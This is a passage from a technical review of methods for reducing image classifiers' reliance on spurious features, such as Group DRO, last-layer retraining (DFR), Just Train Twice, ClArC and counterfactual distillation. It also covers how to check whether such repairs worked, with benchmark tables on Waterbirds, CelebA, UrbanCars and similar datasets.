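The most direct fix is to change the training set so that the feature no longer predicts the label. Balancing the backgrounds in Waterbirds would take 3,314 more photographs of landbirds on water and 1,001 more of waterbirds on land, nearly doubling the dataset.

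Discarding images takes fewer resources. Cutting every group to the size of the smallest leaves 224 images, less than 5% of the training set. Even so, *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) lists a worst-group accuracy of 89.1% for training on a balanced subset, compared with 74.9% for standard training on the full set. The network was already trained on ImageNet, so it didn't have to learn the visual features of birds from 224 images alone.

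Both repairs require group labels. Discarding images also removes variety from the large groups, and discarding too many lowers accuracy in groups where the model used to do well. New photographs can introduce another spurious feature, for instance if they all come from one website. The model will then do better on held-out pictures from that website but not on pictures from elsewhere.

### Group DRO

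Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) keeps all the images but trains on the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss. If $L_g(\theta)$ is the average loss on the training images of group $g$, the objective that Sagawa and colleagues use is

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{q}\ \sum_g q_g L_g(\theta)\qquad\text{with}\quad q_g\ge 0,\ \ \sum_g q_g=1 .$$

The inner maximum puts all the weight on the group with the highest loss. Suppose the loss is 0.05 for landbirds on land, 0.60 for landbirds on water, 0.10 for waterbirds on water and 1.20 for waterbirds on land. The objective is then 1.20, while the average loss over the Waterbirds training set is about 0.10.

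Delzer and Bender explain that, in practice, the algorithm updates the network on all groups at every step, with larger weights for groups that have had high losses so far. It needs a group label for every training image and can overfit small groups, as Nguyen notes in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits* (2022).

Overfitting is a serious problem because a large network can memorise all 56 waterbirds on land. The worst group's training loss is then close to zero, and the objective has nothing left to correct. Sagawa and colleagues therefore tried two ways to keep a ResNet-50 from fitting every image. One was a penalty on large weights 10,000 times stronger than the usual setting, and the other was to stop training early. These are the test results on Waterbirds:

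| Setting | Standard training, worst group | Group DRO, worst group | Group DRO, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual penalty, full training | 60.0% | 76.9% | 97.4% |
| Much stronger penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 96.6% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 93.2% |

A network that can't fit all its training examples will make errors on some of them. With standard training, most of these errors fall on the smallest groups, which is why the same restrictions made the standard network so much worse. On CelebA, Group DRO with the usual settings reached 41.1% accuracy on the worst group, the same as standard training. Adding early stopping to Group DRO raised this to 88.3%.

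Perfect training accuracy in every group with low test accuracy in the smallest is a warning sign of overfitting. Even with the stronger penalty, the gap between training and test accuracy on Waterbirds was 15.4 points for the smallest group (waterbirds on land) and 1.0 for the largest (landbirds on land). Sagawa and colleagues propose adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant the engineer tunes. This addition is about eight times as large for the smallest group as for the largest, so training pushes the smallest group's loss down further.

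### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues leave most of the network alone. Their method, Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), has four steps:

1. Train the network in the standard way on all the training images.
2. Discard the last layer and keep the rest, which turns each image into a list of neural features.
3. Take a held-out set with group labels. Keep the whole smallest group and draw equally many images at random from each of the others.
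4. Fit a new last layer on these images, with a penalty that pushes unneeded weights to zero. Repeat this for ten random draws and average the weights.

A small example shows what the balanced set does to the weights. Let $b$ be $+1$ if the bird looks like a waterbird and $-1$ if it looks like a landbird, and let $g$ be $+1$ for a water background and $-1$ for land. The two kinds of bird are equally common. In the original training set, $b$ matches the label in 90% of the images and $g$ in 95%, independently of each other for a given label. The network has two neural features, one that mixes bird and background and one that responds only to the background:

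$$r_1=b+g,\qquad r_2=g .$$

With log-odds as weights, the best score for "waterbird" (positive for waterbird, negative for landbird) is

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{original set:}\quad & 2.20\,b+2.94\,g \;=\; 2.20\,r_1+0.75\,r_2,\\
\text{balanced set:}\quad & 2.20\,b+0\,g \;=\; 2.20\,r_1-2.20\,r_2 .
\end{aligned}$$

For a typical waterbird on land, $b=1$ and $g=-1$, so $r_1=0$ and $r_2=-1$. The original last layer gives a score of $-0.75$ and predicts "landbird", while the new one gives $+2.20$ and predicts "waterbird". The new layer uses the second feature to subtract the background from the first, so the method can work even if no neural feature responds to the bird alone. But if the network had only $r_1$, a waterbird on land and a landbird on water would both have the value 0, and no last layer could separate them.

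The repair also has a cost. On data like the original training set, the old layer follows the background and is right 95% of the time, while the new one is right 90% of the time. Its accuracy on mismatched backgrounds, however, rises from 0% to 90%. Kirichenko and colleagues' comparison shows the same trade-off in real networks:

| Method | Images that need group labels | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
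|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | None | 74.9% | 98.1% | 46.9% | 95.3% |
| Balanced subset | Training and validation | 89.1% | not given | 85.6% | not given |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 91.4% | 93.5% | 88.9% | 92.9% |
| DFR | Validation | 92.9% | 94.2% | 88.3% | 91.3% |
| Just Train Twice | Validation | 86.7% | 93.3% | 81.1% | 88.0% |

DFR does about as well as Group DRO but needs far fewer group labels, and refitting the last layer takes only minutes even for a network trained on ImageNet. The comparison slightly favours DFR, because it fits weights on the validation images, while Group DRO and Just Train Twice use those images only to choose settings. Kirichenko and colleagues reply that anyone who has group labels for validation images should use them for training too.

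### Whether standard training learns the core features

DFR can only work if the network has learned the core features and merely gives them too little weight. To test this, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on versions of Waterbirds with different shares of matching backgrounds. They then tested them on normal images and on birds against plain grey:

| Training images with a matching background | Worst group, normal images | Worst group, birds on grey |
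|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

When the images had no background, even the network trained only on birds against matching backgrounds recognised birds almost as well as the network trained on balanced data.

Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, tested whether Group DRO learns better features or only a better last layer. On Waterbirds, standard training reached 68.8% accuracy on the worst group and Group DRO reached 90.6%. After they fitted a new last layer for each network on balanced images, the figures were 91.1% and 90.0%. Across six image and text datasets, none of the specialised training methods kept a lead of more than one or two points after this step. Group DRO's advantage seems to come mostly from a better last layer.

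Results on Waterbirds are weak evidence that a network learns the core features from biased training data, because it had probably already learned them from ImageNet. Izmailov and colleagues fitted only a last layer to a ResNet-50 that had never been trained on Waterbirds, and got 88.2% accuracy on the worst group. Training the whole network on Waterbirds before fitting the last layer raised this to 92.9%. For a larger network pretrained on ImageNet-21k, accuracy was 94.0% without that training and 94.3% with it. Training on the dataset itself made more difference for CelebA, satellite images and chest X-rays, so those results are more informative.

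Kirichenko and colleagues also tested networks without pretraining, on stacked pictures like those of Shah and colleagues. The top half showed a digit, which was the spurious feature, and the bottom half showed the core feature, which always determined the label. When the digit also always matched the label, the networks scored 0% on the worst group. A new last layer still recovered the core feature well if it was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it was a car or a truck. When the digit contradicted the label in 1% of the training images, the new layer came close to the best possible accuracy on all three kinds of picture. A network can therefore learn core features even when it appears to ignore them, although a perfect spurious correlation combined with a much harder core feature can prevent this learning.

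Other results also limit the claim. *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023) theoretically analyzes a two-layer network that quickly learns the spurious feature and barely learns the core one. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found on medical data that DFR can improve accuracy on the worst group but remains susceptible to spurious correlations. Kirichenko and colleagues also found a limit when they tried to make an ImageNet network rely less on texture. Refitting the last layer on images with altered textures raised the share of decisions based on shape from 21.4% to 34.0%, while training the whole network on those images gave 81.4%.

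If a model is still biased after DFR, the balanced set may be too small. Delzer and Bender point out that the smallest group limits the size of all the others, so a few unrepresentative images can determine the result. In that case, worst-group accuracy will vary a lot between random draws of the balanced set. If accuracy is stable but low, and adding balanced images doesn't raise it, the network probably hasn't learned the core feature and needs more than a new last layer.

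The balanced images should also be images the network has not trained on, since Kirichenko and colleagues got much better results with held-out data. Nguyen's method does this without a separate dataset by training the feature extractor on one part of the training set and the last layer on another.

### Just Train Twice

When nobody has labelled the groups in the training set, a model's errors can serve as a rough substitute. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, first train a network in the standard way for a limited number of steps and collect the set $E$ of training images that it gets wrong. They then train a second network, counting each of these images $\lambda$ times:

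$$\min_\theta\ \ \lambda\sum_{(x,y)\in E}\ell(\theta;(x,y))+\sum_{(x,y)\notin E}\ell(\theta;(x,y)).$$

Suppose that the first network misclassifies 40 of the 56 waterbirds on land and 15 of the 1,057 on water, and that $\lambda$ is 20. The waterbirds on land then count as $40\times20+16=816$ images and those on water as $15\times20+1{,}042=1{,}342$. The ratio of waterbirds on water to those on land falls from about 19:1 to about 1.6:1, without any background labels.

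Averaged over two image and two text datasets, worst-group accuracy rose by 16.2 points compared with standard training, which closed 75% of the gap to Group DRO. Average accuracy fell by 4.2 points. The method avoids most of the group labelling, but it still needs group labels on a validation set. Liu and colleagues used worst-group accuracy on that set to choose $\lambda$ and the length of the first training run, and they found the labels essential.

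The first network has to learn the shortcut without memorising the exceptions. If it trains for too long, $E$ will be nearly empty, and the second network will be no better than the first. Mislabelled images are also a problem, because they are likely to end up in $E$, where each counts 20 times. An engineer can check for both problems by looking at the size of $E$ and a random sample of its images.

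Qiu and colleagues (2023) later combined this idea with DFR. According to Kirichenko and colleagues, the combined method refits the last layer on held-out training images and gives more weight to those with a high loss, so the images don't have to be balanced by group.

### Tuning on low-spuriosity images

An engineer can learn more from a spuriosity ranking than from a list of errors, because the ranking is based on features that people have identified as spurious. Wang and colleagues tuned only the last layer, using the 100 training images with the lowest spuriosity from each of the 357 ImageNet classes with a known spurious feature. To limit the loss of overall accuracy, they stopped when the spurious gap fell below 5 points.

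In five networks of different kinds, the spurious gap fell by 10 to 20 points, and accuracy on ordinary validation images fell by 1 to 3 points. Tuning on 100 random images per class did not close the gap. Neither did tuning on images the original model had misclassified, which also lowered accuracy more. At least on ImageNet, then, knowing which images lack the spurious feature was more useful than knowing which ones the model gets wrong.

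The gap can shrink without the model getting better at recognising otters on land. After the tuning, accuracy on high-spuriosity images was far lower than after random tuning, which accounts for part of the smaller gap. Engineers should therefore report both accuracies, not only the difference. Tuning for too long could teach the model the opposite shortcut, because almost every otter in the tuning set is out of the water. A negative gap would be a sign of this.

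### Choosing a subset by difficulty

Another possibility is to keep only the harder part of the training set, in the hope that it contains more images that contradict the shortcut. Dharmasiri and colleagues tested this in 2025 as part of their study of small training subsets, called coresets. They kept 40% of the images and measured worst-group accuracy:

| Images kept | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
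| Random | 58.2% | 58.9% |
| Hardest | 74.6% | 38.3% |
| Easiest | 30.2% | 79.0% |
| Random, balanced by group as far as possible | 83.3% | 71.1% |

Keeping the hardest images helped on Waterbirds but hurt performance on CelebA, where keeping the easiest ones worked best, possibly because hair colour is often ambiguous and many of the hardest portraits therefore have doubtful labels. An engineer cannot tell which case applies without group labels on at least a validation set.

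The hardest images helped only when the subset was larger than about 10% of the data on Waterbirds and about 40% on MetaShift. With smaller subsets, both average and worst-group accuracy dropped.

Dharmasiri and colleagues also compared small subsets with the same number of images from each group. On the two datasets they show, choosing the hardest images within each group gave results similar to or worse than choosing at random. This is a concern for Just Train Twice too, because it searches for minority images by their difficulty and so will tend to find the least typical ones.

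### Penalties and noise outside the object

If the audit has located the object in each image, training can discourage the model from using anything else. *Right for the Right Reasons*, a 2017 method that Delzer and Bender describe, adds a penalty to the loss whenever a heatmap gives high scores to regions a person has marked as irrelevant. The engineer needs masks for the training images and must choose the penalty's weight.

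Singla and colleagues combine a penalty of this kind with noise in what they call Core Risk Minimization. Their mask $c$ is 1 on pixels that belong to the object and 0 elsewhere, with values in between at uncertain places. The objective is the expected loss on images with random noise $z$ outside the object:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,c,y)}\ \mathbb{E}_{z}\ \ell\big(\theta;(x+z\odot(1-c),\,y)\big).$$

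If an image has no mask, the engineer sets $c$ to 1 everywhere, and the objective reduces to standard training for that image. The additional penalty is

$$\lVert(1-c)\odot\nabla_x\,\ell(\theta;(x,y))\rVert^2 ,$$

which is large when small changes outside the object would change the loss. The masks come from the core features that crowd workers identified in the robust network, so nobody had to outline objects in a million photographs by hand. The researchers left out the noise in a random half of the training batches, because networks that always saw it adapted to it and did worse on clean images.

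They trained ResNet-50s four times with each method and measured core accuracy (with noise outside the object) and spurious accuracy (with noise on it):

| Training | Clean accuracy | Core accuracy | Spurious accuracy | Relative core sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.4% | 52.0% | 12.1% | 0.62 |
| Noise | 73.7% | 59.2% | 11.5% | 0.69 |
| Penalty | 75.1% | 54.4% | 12.4% | 0.63 |
| Both | 75.0% | 63.9% | 9.0% | 0.76 |

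Core accuracy rose by about 12 points with no loss of clean accuracy, which is unusual among these repairs. But the test added the same kind of noise to the same kind of region as the training did. A network that has learned to tolerate noise outside the object will score better even if it still relies on water to recognize otters. Relative core sensitivity doesn't fully correct for this, so accuracy on natural images with low spuriosity would be a better test.

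Penalties can also miss a dependence because the gradient $\nabla_x\ell$ measures the effect of tiny changes. It can be close to zero when a model is very sure of its answer, even though replacing the entire background might change the prediction. A model has this problem if its penalty is low during training but swapping the background changes its predictions.

The masks have to be fairly accurate too. If they leave out a duck's tail, the model will learn to ignore tails. Covering parts of the image without masks to guide the choice is riskier. Izmailov and colleagues found that erasing random blocks during training hurt results on Waterbirds, probably because a block is more likely to hide a whole bird than a whole background.

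### Removing a direction from the activations

Some features have no location, or they overlap with the object. An engineer can instead look for the feature's direction in the activations of one layer. The methods known as ClArC (Class Artifact Compensation), which Delzer and Bender review, start with images of a single class, some with the feature and some without. If $q$ is 1 for images with the feature and 0 for the others, and $a$ is the vector of activations, one estimate of the direction is

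$$v=\frac{\mathrm{cov}[a,q]}{\mathrm{var}[q]} .$$

Since $q$ has only two values, this equals the average activations of images with the feature minus the average activations of images without it. Using images from only one class keeps the core features out of the difference as much as possible.

Projective ClArC (P-ClArC) scales $v$ to length 1 and inserts a step that replaces each image's component along $v$ with a fixed value:

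$$a' = a - v\,v^{\top}(a-\bar a_0),$$

where $\bar a_0$ is the average for the images without the feature. If the feature occurs in only one class, this may be enough without any retraining. Otherwise, the engineer also fine-tunes the layers after the new step but keeps the earlier ones fixed, because they could otherwise learn to encode the feature in another direction. Augmentative ClArC does the reverse and gives every image the feature's average value. It always needs fine-tuning, since the model would otherwise tend to assign every image to the class associated with the feature.

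The projection works well only if the spurious and core features are at right angles. Suppose that a waterbird image has activations of 3 for water and 2 for a webbed foot, and that images without water average 0.5 and 2. With the correct direction $v=(1,0)$, the projection gives $(0.5,\,2)$, which removes the water and preserves the foot. If the estimate is tilted to $v=(0.8,\,0.6)$, the projection gives $(1.4,\,0.8)$, which removes more than half of the foot activation and leaves some of the water.

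P-ClArC also changes the activations for every class, including those for which the feature is core. Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC) avoids this. It fine-tunes the network with an extra loss,

$$L=L_{\text{classification}}+\lambda\left(\nabla_a\big[m\cdot f(a)\big]\cdot v\right)^2 ,$$

where $f(a)$ is the vector of class scores. The penalty is large when a small step along $v$ would change the scores, and the engineer can exempt a class by setting its entry in $m$ to zero. According to Delzer and Bender, the developers of RR-ClArC found that it usually reduced the dependence more than the other two versions.

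An engineer can check any of these methods by counting how many predictions change when the feature changes, or by training a linear classifier to detect the feature from the activations after a projection. If the predictions still change or the classifier still succeeds, the estimate of the direction was poor or the feature occupies more than one direction. If accuracy falls on images that never had the feature, the repair has also removed core information.

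### SpuFix

SpuFix, a repair by Neuhaus and colleagues, needs neither retraining nor new labels. It uses the robust network's components that they had marked as spurious, such as the one for feeders in "hummingbird". If $\alpha_l(x)$ is the contribution of that component, SpuFix subtracts it from the score of the class whenever it is positive:

$$s_k^{\text{fixed}}(x)=s_k(x)-\max(\alpha_l(x),\,0).$$

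Suppose a photograph of an empty feeder scores 10 for "hummingbird", with 3 of that coming from the feeder, and 8 for "bee". Subtracting the feeder's contribution lowers the "hummingbird" score to 7, so the classifier predicts "bee". The correction applies to a single class, so the feeder can still count as evidence for others. To repair a different ImageNet classifier, the engineer first has to find a matching direction in its activations.

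SpuFix can correct only the features on its list, and it lowers the scores of real hummingbirds at feeders. If the model starts to miss those birds, the component probably contained part of the bird as well as the feeder.

### Edited images and a teacher

Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) creates the missing images instead of reweighting the existing ones. Delzer and Bender describe the procedure as follows:

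1. For each training image, an image generator makes a small, realistic change that is just enough for the model to predict another class.
2. A teacher, ideally an expert in the subject, decides which class the edited picture shows.
3. If it still shows the original class, the edit must have changed something irrelevant. The picture goes into the training set with its original label. The other edited pictures are discarded.
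4. The engineer fine-tunes the model on the larger set or trains a new one, and repeats the process if necessary.

Suppose a generator replaces the lake behind a gull with trees and the model changes its answer to "landbird". The teacher still labels the picture a waterbird, which adds a waterbird on land to the training set. This can work even if the original set had none, whereas Group DRO and DFR need examples from every group. Nobody has to name the feature or label groups in advance, but the teacher has to judge many pictures. In experiments, a second model without the bias often replaces the teacher, which takes less work but assumes that such a model already exists.

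The method measures progress by feedback accuracy, the share of edited pictures for which the teacher agrees that the class has changed. If the teacher agrees with 300 out of 1,000 edits, feedback accuracy is 30%, and it should approach 100% as the model improves. However, if the generator can't alter a faint watermark, no edit will reveal that the model relies on it, and feedback accuracy may still be high.

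The method is also hard to use with many classes, because the generator makes edits for one pair of classes at a time and every ImageNet picture has 999 possible wrong classes. It is practical with two classes, and in Delzer and Bender's 2026 comparison it improved generalisation more consistently than the alternatives, although Bender helped develop the method.

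## Checking that the correction worked

A retrained model may still fail on the images that prompted the repair, or it may get those right and start failing on others. Average accuracy can hide both problems. Counterexamples are images where the spurious feature suggests the wrong label. Checking is hardest when there are few of them, because engineers need them for retraining, choosing settings and testing. Delzer and Bender designed their 2026 comparison of repairs to imitate this situation.

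### Five repairs with eight counterexamples per group

| Dataset | Label | Spurious feature |
|---|---|---|
| Squares (synthetic) | Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background |
| CelebA Smiling | Smiling or not | Opacity of an added watermark |
| CelebA Blond | Blond or not | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Cancerous or healthy tissue | Colour cast from the hospital's equipment |
| Follicles | Maturity of an ovarian follicle | Size of the follicle |

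Delzer and Bender left the Follicles dataset unchanged and built two versions of each of the others. In the symmetric version, the spurious feature has one value in 98% of the first class and the other value in 98% of the second. In the asymmetric version, one class is split evenly between the two values and the other is split 98% to 2%. With 800 training and 200 validation images, each minority group has 8 training and 2 validation images. The test sets are much larger, except the one for Follicles.

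They trained one ResNet-18 per version from random starting weights, then applied each repair to it. The repairs were last-layer retraining (DFR), Group DRO, two methods that work on the feature's direction in the activations (P-ClArC and RR-ClArC), and counterfactual distillation (CFKD), which adds edited images. The table shows worst-group accuracy on the test images, with true group labels for the methods that need them:

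| Dataset | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8% | 88.3% | 53.6% | 37.3% | 50.3% | 4.8% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 12.0% | 78.0% | 81.0% | 63.0% | 58.8% | 50.0% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 7.3% | 51.2% | 32.6% | 27.6% | 4.8% | 34.1% |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 1.0% | 84.4% | 65.4% | 14.3% | 42.7% | 1.5% |
| Blond, symmetric | 38.2% | 52.1% | 55.8% | 38.8% | 39.4% | 35.8% |
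| Blond, asymmetric | 40.6% | 67.9% | 66.1% | 55.8% | 43.0% | 41.8% |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 9.2% | 45.9% | 68.7% | 62.6% | 53.9% | 23.0% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 42.1% | 36.2% | 54.9% | 65.3% | 75.6% | 60.5% |
| Follicles | 48.1% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 70.8% |

CFKD had the highest average group accuracy in six of the nine cases, and Delzer and Bender rank the methods mainly by that measure. Its lead is smaller in worst-group accuracy, where it came first in four cases and RR-ClArC in three. On that measure, CFKD averaged 63.4% across the nine cases and RR-ClArC averaged 60.5%.

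On symmetric Squares, DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 1.8% to only 4.8%, while CFKD raised it to 88.3%. On asymmetric Camelyon17, CFKD lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%, while Group DRO raised it to 75.6%. With CFKD, average group accuracy stayed at 75.4%, so the drop in the worst group was not visible in the average. Delzer and Bender inspected the edited images, which looked plausible, and could not find the cause of the drop.

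They suggest that DFR did badly on Squares partly because a network may represent such simple features better in its earlier layers, which DFR doesn't change. But CFKD also refitted only the last layer in their experiments, so the penultimate layer evidently contained the information. Their other explanation is more convincing. DFR had to use 32 training images, and the network already classified nearly all of them correctly, which left almost no loss to learn from. They acknowledge that held-out images would probably have helped.

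CFKD also had an advantage in this comparison because its teacher, a model trained on a version of the dataset with equal groups, gave it information that the other methods didn't have. Bender helped develop both CFKD and the image editor it uses, though the researchers tuned CFKD much less than the two ClArC methods.

Small differences in the table mean little, because there was only one starting network per version. DFR's drop on symmetric Blond, from 38.2% to 35.8%, is a difference of 4 out of 165 test images. On Follicles, its lead over the other methods probably comes from a single image.

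### When SpRAy supplies the group labels

Delzer and Bender repeated the experiment with group labels from SpRAy, which clusters heatmaps, for every method except CFKD, which doesn't need labels. Automatic clustering almost never produced usable labels, so they mostly drew the clusters by hand on two-dimensional plots. Even though they knew which feature to look for, they got good enough labels in only five of the nine cases.

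On symmetric Squares, 3 of 1,000 labels were wrong. On symmetric Smiling, SpRAy put 30 unsmiling faces in the group with a bold watermark, but only 6 belonged there, and it missed 4 others that did. On asymmetric Camelyon17, about a third of the labels for healthy tissue were wrong.

Some of the failures revealed patterns that an auditor would want to investigate. In CelebA Blond, the clusters often followed background colour instead of gender. In symmetric Camelyon17, they picked out images with a black bar across part of the picture, and all of those images were in one class. Nobody had planted either pattern, and Delzer and Bender had no labels for them and did not pursue them.

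The next table shows worst-group accuracy with true labels, followed by the result with SpRAy's labels:

| Dataset | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 4.8% → 5.0% | 50.3% → 49.0% | 37.3% → 39.7% | 53.6% → 75.2% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 50.0% → 45.2% | 58.8% → 56.0% | 63.0% → 32.2% | 81.0% → 73.8% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 34.1% → 18.8% | 4.8% → 40.8% | 27.6% → 34.6% | 32.6% → 12.6% |
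| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 60.5% → 57.5% | 75.6% → 38.6% | 65.3% → 32.2% | 54.9% → 34.7% |
| Follicles | 70.8% → 66.7% | 66.7% → 59.3% | 66.7% → 66.7% | 66.7% → 45.8% |

Accuracy fell in 14 of the 20 comparisons. Group DRO had succeeded on asymmetric Camelyon17, but its accuracy there dropped below the uncorrected model's 42.1%. Wrong labels can't explain all the changes, because SpRAy's labels for Squares were nearly perfect, yet RR-ClArC gained 21.6 points on the symmetric version and P-ClArC lost 30.8 on the asymmetric one. Delzer and Bender attribute the changes mostly to the way they had to choose among candidate models.

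### Why two validation images can't select a model

They tried many settings for the ClArC methods and kept the model with the highest average group accuracy on the validation set. When a minority group has two images, its accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Classifying one of these images correctly instead of incorrectly raises the average over four groups by 12.5 points. In the symmetric versions, the same change takes 49 images from a large group.

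A confidence interval shows how little two images reveal. If a model classifies both correctly, the lower end of the exact 95% interval is the accuracy $p$ at which this would happen only 2.5% of the time:

$$p^2 = 0.025, \qquad p \approx 0.16 .$$

The model's true accuracy on the group could therefore be anywhere from 16% to 100%. The same method gives these intervals for other results:

| Correct answers | Observed accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
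|---|---|---|
| 0 of 2 | 0% | 0% to 84% |
| 1 of 2 | 50% | 1% to 99% |
| 2 of 2 | 100% | 16% to 100% |
| 16 of 20 | 80% | 56% to 94% |
| 80 of 100 | 80% | 71% to 87% |

Trying many settings makes this worse. A model with a true accuracy of 30% on the group has a 9% chance of classifying both images correctly. Among 20 such models with independent results, the chance that at least one does so is $1-0.91^{20}$, or about 85%. Real candidates' results are not independent, since they are all tested on the same two images, but choosing the highest scorer still favours lucky models.

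In the experiments with P-ClArC on asymmetric Blond, projecting after layer 1 worked best on the validation images, but projecting after layer 6 worked best on the test images. On Follicles with SpRAy's labels, choosing the RR-ClArC model by validation accuracy was hardly better than choosing at random. Unreliable validation results were less of a problem for Group DRO and DFR because they have few settings to search.

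*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that, without group labels, choosing the model with the best accuracy on its worst class worked surprisingly well. This would not help with Delzer and Bender's symmetric datasets, where a classifier that used only the spurious feature would score 98% on both classes and beat one that ignored it and scored 95%. The criterion is more useful when the counterexamples make up a large part of one class.

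### Fixing one dependence can expose another

Each of Delzer and Bender's datasets has one designated spurious feature, but real photographs often have several. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) showed that reducing a model's dependence on one spurious feature can make the model do worse when another is misleading.

The UrbanCars dataset contains images of a car and a second object pasted onto a background. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. The background (an alley or a forest road, for example) and the second object (a fire hydrant or a cow, for example) each match the label in 95% of the 8,000 training images, independently of each other. Only the background conflicts with the label in 4.75% of the images, only the object in another 4.75%, and both in 0.25%, which is 20 images.

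Worst-group accuracy mainly reflects images where both the background and a co-occurring object mislead the model. Li and colleagues therefore also measured how far accuracy drops when only the background misleads and when only the co-occurring object does. They found that even methods designed to reduce dependence on spurious features often reduced it for one cue and increased it for the other.

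In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) later ran several methods on the same dataset. Just Train Twice raised worst-group accuracy from 20.0% to 71.2% and closed the gap for the background. But it widened the gap for the second object to 16.4 points, which worst-group accuracy alone would not have shown.

Li and colleagues also found a naturally occurring case in ImageNet, where many training photographs of cartons have a watermark in Chinese. Adding a similar watermark to every validation image lowered a ResNet-50's overall accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4% but raised its accuracy on cartons by 40 points. Accuracy on cartons rose by 52 points for a second ResNet-50, which was trained on images with altered textures to reduce its dependence on texture. This suggests that the second network depends more on the watermark, but the evidence is less clear than that from UrbanCars, because the extra 12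 points are only 6 of 50 images and the second network's overall accuracy fell less than the first's.

Alavi explains the effect with the same log-odds that determine how much weight the best predictor gives each cue. Suppose that the core cue matches the label in 90% of the training images, the background in 95% and a watermark in 85%. Their weights are 2.20, 2.94 and 1.73. When the core cue is right, the score for the correct class is the core weight, plus the weight of each spurious cue that agrees with the label, minus the weight of each one that misleads. A negative score means an error:

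| Misleading cues | No repair | Watermark repaired | Background repaired | Both repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.88 | 5.14 | 3.93 | 2.20 |
| Watermark only | 3.41 | 5.14 | 0.46 | 2.20 |
| Background only | 0.99 | −0.75 | 3.93 | 2.20 |
| Both | −2.48 | −0.75 | 0.46 | 2.20 |

Repairing only the watermark improves the worst score from −2.48 to −0.75, but the model now also fails when only the background is misleading. The background's weight has not changed. Before the repair, the watermark and the core cue together outweighed it, but the core cue alone does not. So a new failure after a repair doesn't prove that the model has learned to rely more on the other cue. Repairing only the background, the stronger spurious cue, would be enough for the model to classify all four groups correctly.

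Alavi tested this prediction on a version of Waterbirds with an added watermark, averaging over five training runs. The repair was to retrain on images with randomly swapped backgrounds or watermarks:

| Repaired | Only the watermark misleads | Only the background misleads | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.3% | 91.9% | 66.5% |
| Background | 93.5% | not given | 93.4% |
| Watermark | not given | 86.2% | 85.8% |

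Repairing both raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%. In a harder test, pictures of cats and dogs had eight added cues. Repairing four of them lowered accuracy by 42.4 points on images where the only misleading cues were among the other four. These datasets were constructed so that every cue was known and could be edited exactly, so the results show that the effect can be large, but not how often it occurs in practice.

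Less is known about how cues interact during training. *MiMu* (2025) suggests that a model may rely less on a strong cue when a weaker one is also present, and leaves the question to later work. More generally, *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out that most evaluations check whether a model avoids a known shortcut, which doesn't establish that it now uses meaningful features.

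### Why benchmarks disagree

Delzer and Bender found improvements in most of their experiments, but they also cite independent benchmarks in which standard training sometimes matched or beat specialised methods. In one of the largest benchmarks, Yang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models, using 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of images and text. They concluded that existing algorithms make models more robust to some types of shift between training and test data but not others.

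The disagreement comes partly from which datasets the benchmarks include. Yang and colleagues classify only four of the 12 datasets as having a spurious correlation. In others, some classes or attributes are rare, or an attribute in the test set never occurs in training. Group DRO and DFR need images from every group, so a poor result when a group is missing is weak evidence of how well they correct a spurious correlation.

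Even with spurious correlations, the ranking depends on the conditions. Alavi compared standard training with three of the usual methods, starting from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. Spawrious is another benchmark with planted correlations, used here in two versions. The table gives worst-group accuracy:

| Dataset | Standard training | Group DRO | Just Train Twice | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
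| Waterbirds | 74.1% | 86.3% | 80.6% | 92.2% |
| UrbanCars | 20.0% | 80.5% | 71.2% | 86.9% |
| CelebA | 44.8% | 87.6% | 49.8% | 89.9% |
| Spawrious, one-to-one | 55.1% | 80.1% | 53.7% | 71.9% |
| Spawrious, many-to-many | 34.1% | 40.2% | 26.6% | 44.1% |

DFR did best on four of the five datasets, but in Delzer and Bender's study it had the lowest average worst-group accuracy of the five repairs. Their network, unlike Alavi's, was not pretrained, and their minority groups had 8 training images each, compared with 56 for the smallest group in Waterbirds and 1,387 in CelebA. DFR is therefore a sensible first choice for a pretrained network with dozens of held-out counterexamples per group. Engineers who have only a handful of counterexamples will probably gain more from collecting or creating new ones.

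Created counterexamples also need checking. In Alavi's Waterbirds experiment, when the correction targeted only the background, swapping in a bird of the other class without changing the label in 5% of the training images reduced worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. A careless teacher in CFKD could do similar damage. Automatic edits can also fail to change the intended feature. Only 14% to 43% of the generated edits that passed Alavi's automatic check changed the type of background.

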